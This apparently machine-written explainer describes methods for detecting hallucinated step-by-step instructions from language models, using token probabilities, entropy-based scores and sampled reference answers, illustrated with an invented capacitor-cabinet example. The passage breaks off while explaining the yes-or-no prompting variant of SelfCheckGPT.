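# Detecting hallucinated procedures with token probabilities and sampled reference sentences

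## What a hallucinated procedure is and how samples can expose it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The text is fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers call the plausible falsehoods that result "hallucinations". Hallucination detection aims to find these falsehoods before anyone relies on them. Most work in this field deals with single facts such as dates, names and citations. Hallucinations in instructions are harder to detect, and people often ask models for instructions. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project that tests models on how-to questions, cites an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice.

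The best way to check a set of technical instructions is to have someone who understands the equipment's manual compare them with it. Often the manual isn't nearby, and the reader may have asked a model to avoid searching through it. One family of detectors therefore uses only the model. These detectors examine the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask it the same question several more times, and flag whatever the additional answers do not support.

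### Five kinds of error

A hallucinated procedure is a set of instructions from a model that contains an invented or wrong step, value, condition or order, or that does not fit the task. The simplest case is a wrong value, such as the wrong time, torque or temperature for a correct action. An invented step is an action the job does not require. It may be harmless, like an extra wipe with a cloth, or it may break something. A reader who knows the job can spot either error by reading a single sentence.

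A missing step is harder to see because nothing in the text is false. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a model's instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment went straight from notifying the co-owners to signing the transfer. They left out the 30-day wait in which the co-owners may offer to buy the share. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model's recipe for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour that repeats the sifting but omits the cornstarch, so the result is still all-purpose flour.

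A hallucinated procedure can also have the right steps in the wrong order. Rahmani and colleagues shuffled the steps of 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow and asked 12 models to restore the order. The best model restored the published order for 63.0% of the procedures, but for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The test is strict because it counts only the published order as correct, although many jobs can be done in more than one order. When human annotators reviewed 200 of the cleaned-up procedures, a majority of them accepted only 81.5% as correct. When the same model wrote whole procedures itself, an automated judge that tolerated harmless differences in order found no critical failure in 92.1% of them. The ordering scores therefore don't show how often models write steps out of order, but they do suggest that order is a weak point, especially in long procedures.

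Finally, a model can give a sound procedure for the wrong task. Rahmani and colleagues report that a model, when asked how to blur the background in a Zoom call, gave steps for replacing the background with a picture. *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026), a test set of conversations that go off course, has a similar category for assistants, such as when a customer wants to book an apartment viewing and the assistant starts searching for apartments.

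The term "procedural hallucination" has no settled meaning. Burdisso and colleagues use it for a breakdown of process in which every utterance may be true. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial systems in which several AI agents work together, applies it to a required step that an agent skips, reorders or fabricates, and classifies wrong facts separately. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses it for a failure to carry out an instruction whose answer the prompt fully determines, such as counting the letters in a word. "Hallucinated procedure" is broader than the first two usages, since it includes errors such as a wrong waiting time, and has little to do with the third.

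A detector that checks one sentence at a time may catch an error within a sentence, such as a wrong value or an invented step. It can miss errors in the procedure as a whole, passing every sentence even though the procedure is out of order, incomplete or meant for a different machine.

### How a model writes, and why it does not repeat itself

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual conversion, the softmax function:

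$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, $p_j$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each token's probability therefore depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written.

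To see what temperature does, suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 0.87 and the last token's falls to 0.02, so repeated answers look much alike. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and answers vary a good deal. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software takes the most probable token every time.

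A 200-token answer thus results from 200 draws, and one early difference changes the probabilities of everything after it. This is the main reason the same prompt gives different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intentional randomness, which comes from sampling, from implementation randomness, which persists even at temperature zero. Implementation randomness is a lesser cause of the differences, but anyone who runs a sampling-based detector will encounter it.

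*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. After the laboratory rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical.

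Rounding also changes token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four fairly small models repeatedly on the same questions and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. A detector that flags tokens with probabilities below 0.5, for example, will therefore flag some tokens in one run but not in another, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

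The temperature setting also does not always have an effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with an economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation, which states that setting the temperature for its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect. A check in June 2026 supported this, as two calls at temperature zero reached the same correct answer through derivations whose tokens differed. It is worth confirming that the provider applies the setting before interpreting the spread of a model's answers.

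### The central assumption

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) bases its detector on the idea that a model's samples agree when one answer has a high probability and vary when the probability is spread over many answers. The paper's example is the unfinished sentence "Lionel Messi is a". The model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" almost none, probably because Messi appears so often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", many occupations each have a low probability. Repeated sampling therefore gives the same word nearly every time for Messi, but different occupations for Smith, all of which read equally smoothly.

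It is easy to make a model guess in this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. The paper attributes such guesses to training and testing that give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such answers confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with an irrelevant detail, such as the seed of the random number generator. In their medical example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct molecular target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a close relative of that target.

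The assumption can fail in both directions. Sampled answers may differ without any of them being wrong, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, and two competent technicians may do a job in different orders. The model may also have learned an error and repeat it in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not detect such consistent errors.

The further answers that a detector draws are called reference samples. The name is misleading, because each one is just another answer from the model under test, and nobody has verified it. In a benchmark such as *StepBench*, by contrast, the reference is a procedure that people wrote and reviewed. Kalai and colleagues asked a model how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten independent trials it answered "2" or "3". The disagreement is a valid warning sign, but none of the samples gives the correct answer,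 which is 1.

### The cabinet example

The following case is an invention, from the machine to the manual, and it is no guide to real work on electrical equipment. A technician asks a model how to replace the fan in a power cabinet. The cabinet contains capacitors, components that can hold a dangerous charge after the supply is off. The response has five steps:

1. Switch off the supply.
2. Lock the isolator.
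3. Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge.
4. Open the cabinet.
5. Replace the fan.

The manual, which the detector never sees, says 15 minutes. Ten reference samples for the same prompt give this picture:

| Point | Response | Ten reference samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before opening | 5 minutes | 5 minutes in four, 15 minutes in three, 10 minutes in two, no wait in one |
| Test that the terminals are dead | Absent | Present in eight, absent in two |

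Six of the ten samples fail to support the 5-minute wait, which is the kind of disagreement we would expect from a guess under the central assumption. But 5 minutes is also the most common value, so a majority vote would keep the wrong time, and nothing in the samples identifies the three that give the correct one. The response also leaves out the dead test, and a sentence-by-sentence check would miss this because it only examines what the response says.

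### Three signals that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of these detectors often run together three measurements that have different inputs and go wrong in different ways.

Token probabilities describe one wording of one answer. In the cabinet response, the relevant probability is the one the model gave to "5" after writing everything up to "Wait". These probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, and not every provider does. They also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing, so "Wait" may have a low probability merely because "Allow" would have worked as well.

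Measuring agreement among samples requires only their text. For the waiting time, agreement is four out of ten. If every sample were drawn at temperature 1 and began with exactly the same words as the response, the share that continued with "5" would approach the probability of that token. But real samples differ in wording, and some, like the one with no wait, never reach the point where a number is due, so agreement and token probability are related but not interchangeable.

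Distance between sentence embeddings is computed using a separate model, an encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. Sentences about similar things can get similar lists even when they contradict each other. *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models* (Walker, Rothon and colleagues, 2024), a study of offshore wind maintenance, gives an example. "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices" are opposite instructions, but their cosine similarity was 0.81, where 1 means that the two lists point the same way. "Follow safe practices" and "Complete maintenance on the wind turbine" scored 0.12. The study's summary mentions "exploiting probability distributions", which could be mistaken for a reference to token probabilities, but the later version, *SafeLLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024), compares repeated responses by the distance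 between their embeddings.

### The order of the job

A full check on a procedure runs as follows.

1. **Get the probabilities.** Generate the response and save the probability of every token with it, if the provider offers them.
2. **Draw the samples.** Put the same prompt to the same model again, each time in a fresh conversation so that no earlier answer influences the next. Manakul and colleagues took the response at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for sentence-length answers.
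3. **Compare.** Work out, for each sentence of the response, how many samples support it, contradict it or leave it out. In the cabinet example this is where the 5-minute wait comes under suspicion.
4. **Check the steps.** Look at the procedure as a whole: its order, its fit to the task, and any step that the samples have and the response lacks. The dead test turns up here.
5. **Set the threshold.** Choose the score above which a step counts as suspect, using procedures whose errors are already known, and do so before the detector goes to work on live questions.
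6. **Decide.** Release the response, withhold it, or pass the doubtful steps to a qualified person who has the manual.

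## Scoring a response by its own token probabilities

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the probabilities the model assigned to each token as it wrote the cabinet response. A low probability at the "5" in "Wait 5 minutes" could be a sign to the technician that the waiting time is a guess. The check needs no further answers and no second model. But a full response has hundreds of token probabilities, and they are usually averaged, which can hide the only one that matters.

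### Four scores for one sentence

Let $p_i$ be the probability the model gave to token $i$, given the prompt and everything written before it. Most detectors start from the negative log-probability, $-\ln p_i$, which is 0 when the model was certain of the token and grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a sentence of $m$ tokens, the mean and the maximum are

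$$\text{mean} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{i}\,(-\ln p_i)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$$

It puts sentences in the same order as the mean does, on a scale that starts at 1.

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at a position, whichever token it went on to write. The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

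$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\ln p_i(v)$$

Suppose the model splits "Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge." into ten tokens, with two for "capacitors" and one for the full stop. It gives "5" a probability of 0.40 and each of the other nine tokens 0.95. The alternatives to "5" are "15" at 0.30, "10" at 0.20 and "30" at 0.10. The right-hand column of the table shows what the scores would be if "5" also had a probability of 0.95, with a single alternative at 0.05.

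| Score | "5" at 0.40 | "5" at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.14 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Maximum negative log-probability | 0.92 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Perplexity | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Entropy at the number | 1.28 nats | 0.20 nats |

Four equally likely values would have an entropy of 1.39 nats, so an entropy of 1.28 means the model was very uncertain which of the four to choose. The maximum also reflects this uncertainty, but the mean hardly does, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.87 each, none of them doubtful, would also average 0.14. In a longer text, the doubtful token affects the mean even less. If the response had 40 tokens and the other 39 each had a probability of 0.95, its mean would be 0.07 nats, compared with 0.05 for a response with no doubtful number.

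The maximum doesn't dilute in this way, but it tends to rise with length because a long text has more chances to contain an odd word. Entropy can miss an error when the model happens to draw an unlikely token. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that perplexity depends on the tokens the model actually wrote, while entropy uses the full distribution. Suppose a model gives the correct "15" a probability of 0.90 and "5" a probability of 0.10, then draws "5". The negative log-probability of that token is high, at 2.30 nats, but the entropy is only 0.33 nats.

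Manakul and colleagues used the means and maxima of both quantities as baselines for their sampling method. Most of the detectors below are attempts to get more information from the same numbers.

### Unlikely words and likely errors

A token may have a low probability only because several words would fit, here "Wait", "Allow" and "Leave". If "Wait" had a probability of 0.35 in the cabinet response, its negative log-probability would be 1.05 nats, higher than the number's 0.92. A detector that flags the most surprising token would then flag a harmless verb.

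The opposite failure, a wrong word with a high probability, is more dangerous. A model that had seen "5 minutes" in the manuals of many similar cabinets might give "5" a probability of 0.98, which would make the wrong waiting time look like one of the safest words in the response. Probability measures how well a word fits what the model learned, and the model may have learned something false or something about a different machine. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector has this limit, since no test on entropies can separate wrong answers from right ones if both produce the same entropies, for example because the training data were incorrect.

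In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested whether token scores can find the wrong words in a text. A journal published the paper that September as *HalluEntity*, which is also the name of its data set. The data set contains 157 biographies by ChatGPT, cut into 18,785 short units such as a date, a place or a phrase. The labels come from an existing collection of fact-checked statements about the same biographies. GPT-4o matched those statements to the units, and the researchers checked and corrected the matches. About 15% of the units were wrong.

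The table gives results using token probabilities from Llama 3 8B, an open model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong unit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision is the share of flagged units that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong units that the score flags, both at the threshold that best balances them.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
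|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The methods in the first two rows are barely better than chance. An average biography has about 120 units, of which 18 are wrong. At these rates, the negative log-probability flags roughly 74 units to catch 13 of the errors, which saves a reader little work compared with checking every unit.

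Claim-conditioned probability is meant to keep differences in wording from affecting the score. A separate model for natural language inference, which judges whether one text entails or contradicts another, is applied to the ten most likely alternatives to each token. The score then counts only the alternatives that entail or contradict what the response says. In the cabinet sentence, "Allow" would agree with "Wait" and the verb's score would drop to zero, while "15" and "10" would contradict "5" and the score for "5" would stay at 0.92. The method suits waiting times well. It didn't help on the biographies, where it flagged everything at its best threshold.

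SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) weights each token by how much removing it changes the meaning of the sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that it missed many errors in names, because deleting "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz hardly changes the sentence's embedding. SAR may well miss a wrong "5" in a waiting time for the same reason, since the sentence is still about waiting when the number is removed.

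Focus did best. It ignores function words, adds negative log-probability to an entropy term, corrects for how rare a word is, and carries some of the uncertainty about earlier tokens over to later ones. This last step requires the model's attention weights, so anyone who can only query a hosted model can't use Focus. It also flagged many correct names, such as the film "A Bronx Tale" in the biography of an actress who did appear in it.

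Several of the study's findings are worrying for technical instructions. Numbers were wrong 36.2% of the time, more often than nouns or names. Errors also became more common towards the ends of sentences, rising from 9% among the first six words to 36% among the last six. The model's confidence rose too, so the negative log-probability missed more of the errors late in a sentence. An instruction like "Before you open the cabinet, wait 5 minutes" puts the number near the end, where this score is weakest. When errors were sparse, as they would be in a procedure with one wrong value among thirty correct ones, every method had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only around 0.2.

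This conclusion is weaker because the test used biographies rather than procedures, and the probabilities came from 17 other models rather than from ChatGPT, which wrote the text. Other kinds of detectors do at best slightly better by AUROC on the same data. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-5.2 when asked to find the hallucinations, the same as Focus, and 0.80 for its own method, which breaks the text into separate facts and verifies them.

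### A classifier on four probabilities

One response to weak single scores is to combine several and let a classifier learn the weights from labelled examples. An early version appears in the work of Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*. It reduces a whole response to four numbers:

- the lowest token probability;
- the average token probability;
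- the largest gap, at any position, between the likeliest token and the token in the response;
- the smallest gap, at any position, between the likeliest and the least likely token in the vocabulary.

For the cabinet sentence, the lowest probability is 0.40 and the average is 0.895. The third number is 0 because "5" was the most likely choice. If the response had said "10", the gap would have been 0.20. The fourth is about 0.40, since the least likely token in a large vocabulary has a probability near zero.

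The probabilities come from an evaluator model, which reads the response token by token and need not be the model that wrote it. Quevedo and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the four numbers. They tested them mainly on HaluEval, which pairs each question or document with one correct and one hallucinated answer. Trained on a tenth of the data, the neural network reached 98% accuracy on summaries and 95% on question answering with its best evaluators, but only 66% on dialogue. On general user queries, its accuracy was 81% but its F1 was 1%, because it put nearly every answer in the larger class.

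The high figures are suspect because accuracy was just as good when the evaluator was given only the answers, without the documents or questions (99% on summaries and 96% on questions). Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without its source. The researchers ruled out a leak of test data and suggested that the way HaluEval was built had left a pattern in the probabilities, which the classifier learned.

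On a second data set, which contained 3,582 sentences written by six models continuing Wikipedia articles, removing the context did worsen the classifier's performance, as it should. With the context, the classifier did reasonably well, though a method that reads a model's internal states beat it for five of the six models. On a third data set, of plain true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, it did worse than the existing baseline. This last result is the most relevant to the technician's problem, because "The capacitors need 5 minutes" is also a bare claim, with no source document and no odd phrasing.

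### HALT and the order of the doubts

The average or minimum token probability doesn't show where in the response the model was uncertain. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps that information by treating the log-probabilities as a time series.

At each position, HALT takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives. It adds five derived features, for a total of 25 numbers per token: the average of the 20 values, the rank of the chosen token, the entropy of all 20, the entropy of the alternatives alone, and the change since the previous token in how close the choice was. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters takes only these numbers as input, not the text, and processes the sequence forwards and backwards. It then averages its results over the 15% of positions with the strongest signal and outputs a single probability that the response contains a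 hallucination.

The 20 most likely tokens are enough to estimate entropy closely, because they held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. The most likely token alone held only 57% to 65%.

For training and testing, Shapiro and colleagues rearranged existing data sets into ten groups, including question answering, summaries, mathematics and code. They trained on about 60,000 responses from four groups and kept the other six for testing, but used examples from all ten to choose settings. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful responses. HALT scored 0.67 overall. Perplexity scored 0.34, and a text classifier 30 times larger than HALT, trained on other data, scored 0.64. Random guesses in the right proportions would score 0.507.

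The order of the values seems to carry information. The best conventional classifier scored 0.43 when given summary statistics instead of the sequence. Response length, an obvious alternative explanation, had an AUROC of 0.56 on its own, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

HALT's results varied across groups. On code, it scored 0.48, while one of its input features, the entropy of the alternatives, scored 0.67 when used alone. In a separate test on text that the model had written itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, but 0.65 on conversational questions and 0.59 on news summaries. The sampling detector of Manakul and colleagues scored 0.65 on SQuAD, 0.91 on conversational questions and 0.68 on news summaries, but it needed 20 extra answers per question.

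None of the ten groups consists of instructions for physical work. HALT also produces only one verdict per response, so it could flag a possible error in the technician's five steps but could not identify the waiting time as the error. Shapiro and colleagues list locating the incorrect passage as future work.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score and its guarantee

Villani and colleagues use a more statistical method, the Calibrated Entropy Score, to check in two stages whether the entropies in a new answer resemble those in answers known to be correct.

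First, a set of answers is collected from the model, and a human expert or another model removes the wrong ones. Pooling the token entropies of the remaining answers gives a function $\hat F_0(z)$, the share of tokens in correct answers whose entropy is at most $z$.

Then, for a new answer, the method looks up its mean entropy $\bar h$ and its highest entropy $h_{\max}$ in that function and takes the geometric mean:

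$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

In the wait sentence, the highest entropy is 1.28 nats, and the mean is about 0.31 if each of the nine confident tokens had a single alternative. Suppose 70% of the tokens in correct answers have an entropy below 0.31 and 96% have one below 1.28. The score is then $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.96}$, or about 0.82, which is too high if it exceeds a set threshold. Because the score includes the maximum, one very uncertain token can raise it even when the average entropy is low, as the cabinet case requires.

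The method comes with a mathematical guarantee: as answers get longer, the rates of false alarms and of missed hallucinations both shrink exponentially towards zero. For false alarms, the bound is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens, $\mu_0$ the mean entropy of correct text, $\mu$ the mean entropy that the threshold tolerates, and $d$ the number of tokens over which the entropy runs. The bound is loose at ordinary lengths. With the top 20 tokens, a margin of 0.1 nats and an answer of 100 tokens, it permits false alarms on 80% of correct answers, and it takes about 1,340 tokens to bring that down to 5%. The true rate may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

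The assumptions are the bigger difficulty. The theorem assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues found this roughly right for most answers, with a median correlation of 0.06 between neighbouring tokens, though about 16% of answers had correlations above 0.3. The theorem also assumes that wrong answers have a higher mean entropy than correct ones, and that their entropies can reach values that correct text never reaches. That is doubtful, because a free choice between "Wait", "Allow" and "Leave" can produce high entropy in a correct answer too.

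The theorem assumes that every token of a hallucinated answer comes from the "hallucinated" distribution. But in a forty-token procedure with one wrong number, thirty-nine tokens behave like correct text, and making the procedure longer adds more correct tokens. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the case that matters most here. Scoring each step separately would avoid this dilution, but the method loses power below about ten tokens, which is the length of the wait sentence.

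Across 80 combinations of ten models and eight question-answering sets, with up to 500 answers each, the new method had a modest median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity, which needs no calibration. The evaluation used the same answers to build the reference function and to test the score, which if anything favours the new method. Villani and colleagues argue that the shape of the entropy distribution carries information beyond its average. Their statistical tests support this, but the final score captures very little of that information. They report that the method performed statistically on a par with semantic entropy and other methods that need ten further answers. A reference pool that mixed right and wrong answers worked as well as a sorted one. All the answers were short, and whether the method works on long texts is an open question.

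### Getting the probabilities, or borrowing them

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can record the full distribution at every token. For hosted models, access to token probabilities depends on the provider. Shapiro and colleagues write that most current interfaces return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, usually up to 20. Villani and colleagues obtained the top 20 for GPT-4o mini and three versions of GPT-4.1 through Microsoft's Azure service, but warn that some providers release none. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the same access may not be available for their successors. The same study notes that users can't change the temperature of GPT-5.4, one of its judges.

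It is safest to look up the exact model in the provider's current documentation and then send a short test request to see whether it returns log-probabilities, and for how many alternative tokens. It is also worth saving them with the response, because Fu and colleagues found that mid-range probabilities vary from run to run, so a later request may not reproduce them.

If the provider doesn't release token probabilities, a second model can read the finished response and compute its own. These reflect the second model's uncertainty, not the original model's. In the cabinet example, the original model gave "5" a probability of 0.40. A second model might give it 0.80 if it had learned a different rule of thumb, or 0.05 if its training data included no such cabinet.

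In tests, the loss is often smaller than this suggests. Quevedo and colleagues found that other models frequently did as well as the one that wrote the text. For sentences by the model GPT-J, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.81 with GPT-J's own probabilities and 0.86 with those of a Llama model. For sentences by another model, OPT, OPT's own probabilities worked best among those of the seven models. Quevedo and colleagues argue that the probabilities of a model with different training data may reveal errors that the writing model's own can't. HALT's main results also come from running Llama 3.1 8B on responses written by other models and people.

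The tuning does not carry over from one model to another. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the HALT detector built for Llama to probabilities from Qwen, another open model, macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The detector built for Qwen fell from 0.63 to 0.51 when applied to Llama, barely above the 0.507 of random guessing. Each model has its own typical level of uncertainty, so a threshold or detector tuned on one model's probabilities has to be recalibrated for another.

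### When the model reasons before it answers

Many recent models reason at length before answering, and providers often hide this reasoning. This undermines probability scores even when the provider returns them.

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, which for the answer includes the reasoning. Suppose the cabinet model is as unsure as before, and in its hidden reasoning it settles on 5 minutes, as it would in 40% of attempts. When it writes the visible step, the preceding text already contains "so the wait is 5 minutes". The model is then very likely to repeat that number, and "5" gets a probability of perhaps 0.99. The maximum negative log-probability of the sentence drops from 0.92 to 0.05 nats, and the instruction now looks confident on every score in the first table.

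In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer,

$$p(a\mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r\mid x)\;p(a\mid x, r)$$

The left-hand side is the model's overall probability of answering "5", about 0.40. The log-probabilities returned with the answer give only the last factor, for the single line of reasoning the model happened to generate. The uncertainty is in $p(r\mid x)$, which the user cannot access.

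Visible text has the same effect on a small scale. If step 4 of the response said "After 5 minutes, open the cabinet", the second "5" would look far more certain than the first, although it is the same guess. A reader can trace that number back to where it first appeared, but can't do so when the reasoning is hidden. The way to reveal the uncertainty then is to ask the whole question again in a new conversation, so that the model has to work out a waiting time from the start.

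## Generating reference sentences and scoring a response against them

SelfCheckGPT also works by asking the whole question again. Manakul and colleagues designed it in 2023 for hosted models that don't provide token probabilities, and many later sampling detectors are variations on it. The user takes one response to check, draws N more answers to the same prompt as reference samples, and scores each sentence of the response from 0 (the samples support it) to 1 (they don't).

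The check uses the samples only for comparison and doesn't change the instructions the technician reads. Because it scores each sentence separately, it can point to the 5-minute wait in the cabinet response, which a detector that gives one verdict per response can't do.

This plan doesn't specify how a program should compare a sentence with a sample. Manakul and colleagues tried five methods, and the choice of method greatly affects the result.

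### Similarity, questions and contradiction

The first comparison uses BERTScore, an existing measure of how alike two sentences are. A language encoder turns each token into an embedding that depends on its context. BERTScore pairs each token in one sentence with the closest token in the other and combines the similarities into one number. For a sentence $r$ of the response, the detector finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages over the samples:

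$$S_{\text{BERT}}(r) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{k} B(r, s^n_k)$$

Here $s^n_k$ is sentence $k$ of sample $n$, and $B$ is the BERTScore. Conflicting technical instructions can differ in only one token, as in "Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" and "Wait 15 minutes for the capacitors to discharge", so BERTScore can rate them as nearly identical. Suppose the four samples that agree with the response have a similarity of 1.00, the five that give another time have 0.97, and the sample with no wait has 0.60. The average is 0.945 and the score is 0.055, so the waiting time appears almost fully supported even though only four of the ten samples agree with it.

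The second comparison turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. One model writes a question such as "How long should the technician wait before opening the cabinet?" with several possible answers. A second model answers it from the response, then from each sample, and the score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different answer. In the cabinet example, nine samples contain an answer and five of them disagree with the response, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56. Manakul and colleagues refined this count to give less weight to questions that can't be answered from a text. The approach suits numbers, but only if the question is about the number. If the question were about what the capacitors must do before the cabinet is opened, the answers would all agree.

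The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, with the whole sample as the premise and the sentence as the claim. Manakul and colleagues dropped the classifier's "neutral" output and kept the scores for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$:

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

The sentence's score is the average contradiction probability over all samples. Dropping the neutral output causes a problem when a sample doesn't mention the point. If the classifier gives such a sample 96% neutral, 1% entailment and 3% contradiction, the formula turns this into a 75% chance of contradiction. The result depends on a few percentage points, so a step that many samples leave out can get an almost arbitrary score.

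### Building a probability model out of the samples

The n-gram variant needs no second model. It estimates word probabilities from their counts in the samples, then measures how surprising the response is under those probabilities. These estimates are a rough substitute for the token probabilities that the provider withholds.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The simplest case is the unigram model, where $n$ is 1 and every token stands alone:

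$$\tilde p(w) = \frac{c_{\text{samples}}(w) + c_{\text{response}}(w)}{M}$$

Here $c$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs and $M$ is the total number of tokens in all the texts. The response is part of the count so that none of its tokens has a probability of zero. A sentence with tokens $w_1$ to $w_J$ then has an average score and a maximum score:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ln \tilde p(w_j) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_j\,(-\ln \tilde p(w_j))$$

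These scores have no upper limit, unlike those of the other four variants.

Suppose the cabinet response and its ten samples have 60 tokens each, 660 in all, and the step numbers have been removed. Three tokens of the wait sentence might have the following values.

| Token | Count | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minutes" | 10 | 0.015 | 4.19 nats |
| "5" | 5 | 0.008 | 4.88 nats |
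| "discharge" | 3 | 0.005 | 5.39 nats |

The number is more surprising than "minutes", as it should be. But "discharge" is more surprising still, because most samples happened to contain "lose their charge" instead, so the sentence's maximum score comes from a harmless verb. Step numbers have to be removed before counting. Otherwise, if all eleven texts label a step "5.", the count for "5" rises from 5 to 16, its negative log-probability falls to 3.72 nats, and the disputed number looks safer than "minutes".

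A more serious weakness is that a unigram model counts words without regard to their position, so it can't detect a number attached to the wrong step. For example, all ten samples might give a wait of 15 minutes and a fan-screw torque of 5 newton metres, while the response swaps the two numbers. Each number still occurs eleven times in the eleven texts, so each has a negative log-probability of 4.09 nats, the same as in a correct response.

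A bigram model, where $n$ is 2, takes the previous token into account:

$$\tilde p(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{c(w_{j-1}\,w_j)}{c(w_{j-1})}$$

If every text uses "Wait" once, directly before the number, "Wait 15" occurs ten times and "Wait 5" occurs once, in the response. The probability of "5" after "Wait" is then 1/11, which gives a negative log-probability of 2.40 nats. The correct number would have scored 0. This catches the swap only because the number directly follows "Wait". In "Wait for 5 minutes", the previous token is "for", which could come before any number in the procedure. Longer n-grams cover more context, but most long runs of words occur in only one text, so ordinary rewording starts to look like an error.

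### Asking a model whether each sample supports the sentence

The fifth variant uses a language model to compare the response with the samples. For each sample, a program prompts the model with the sample as context and one sentence of the response, and requests a yes-or-no answer on whether the context supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and any other output as 0.5. The score is the average over the samples.

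For the wait sentence, four samples support the 5 minutes, five contradict it by giving 10 or 15 minutes, and one is silent because it has no wait at all:

$$\frac{0\times 4 + 1\times 5 + 0.5\times 1}{10} = 0.55$$

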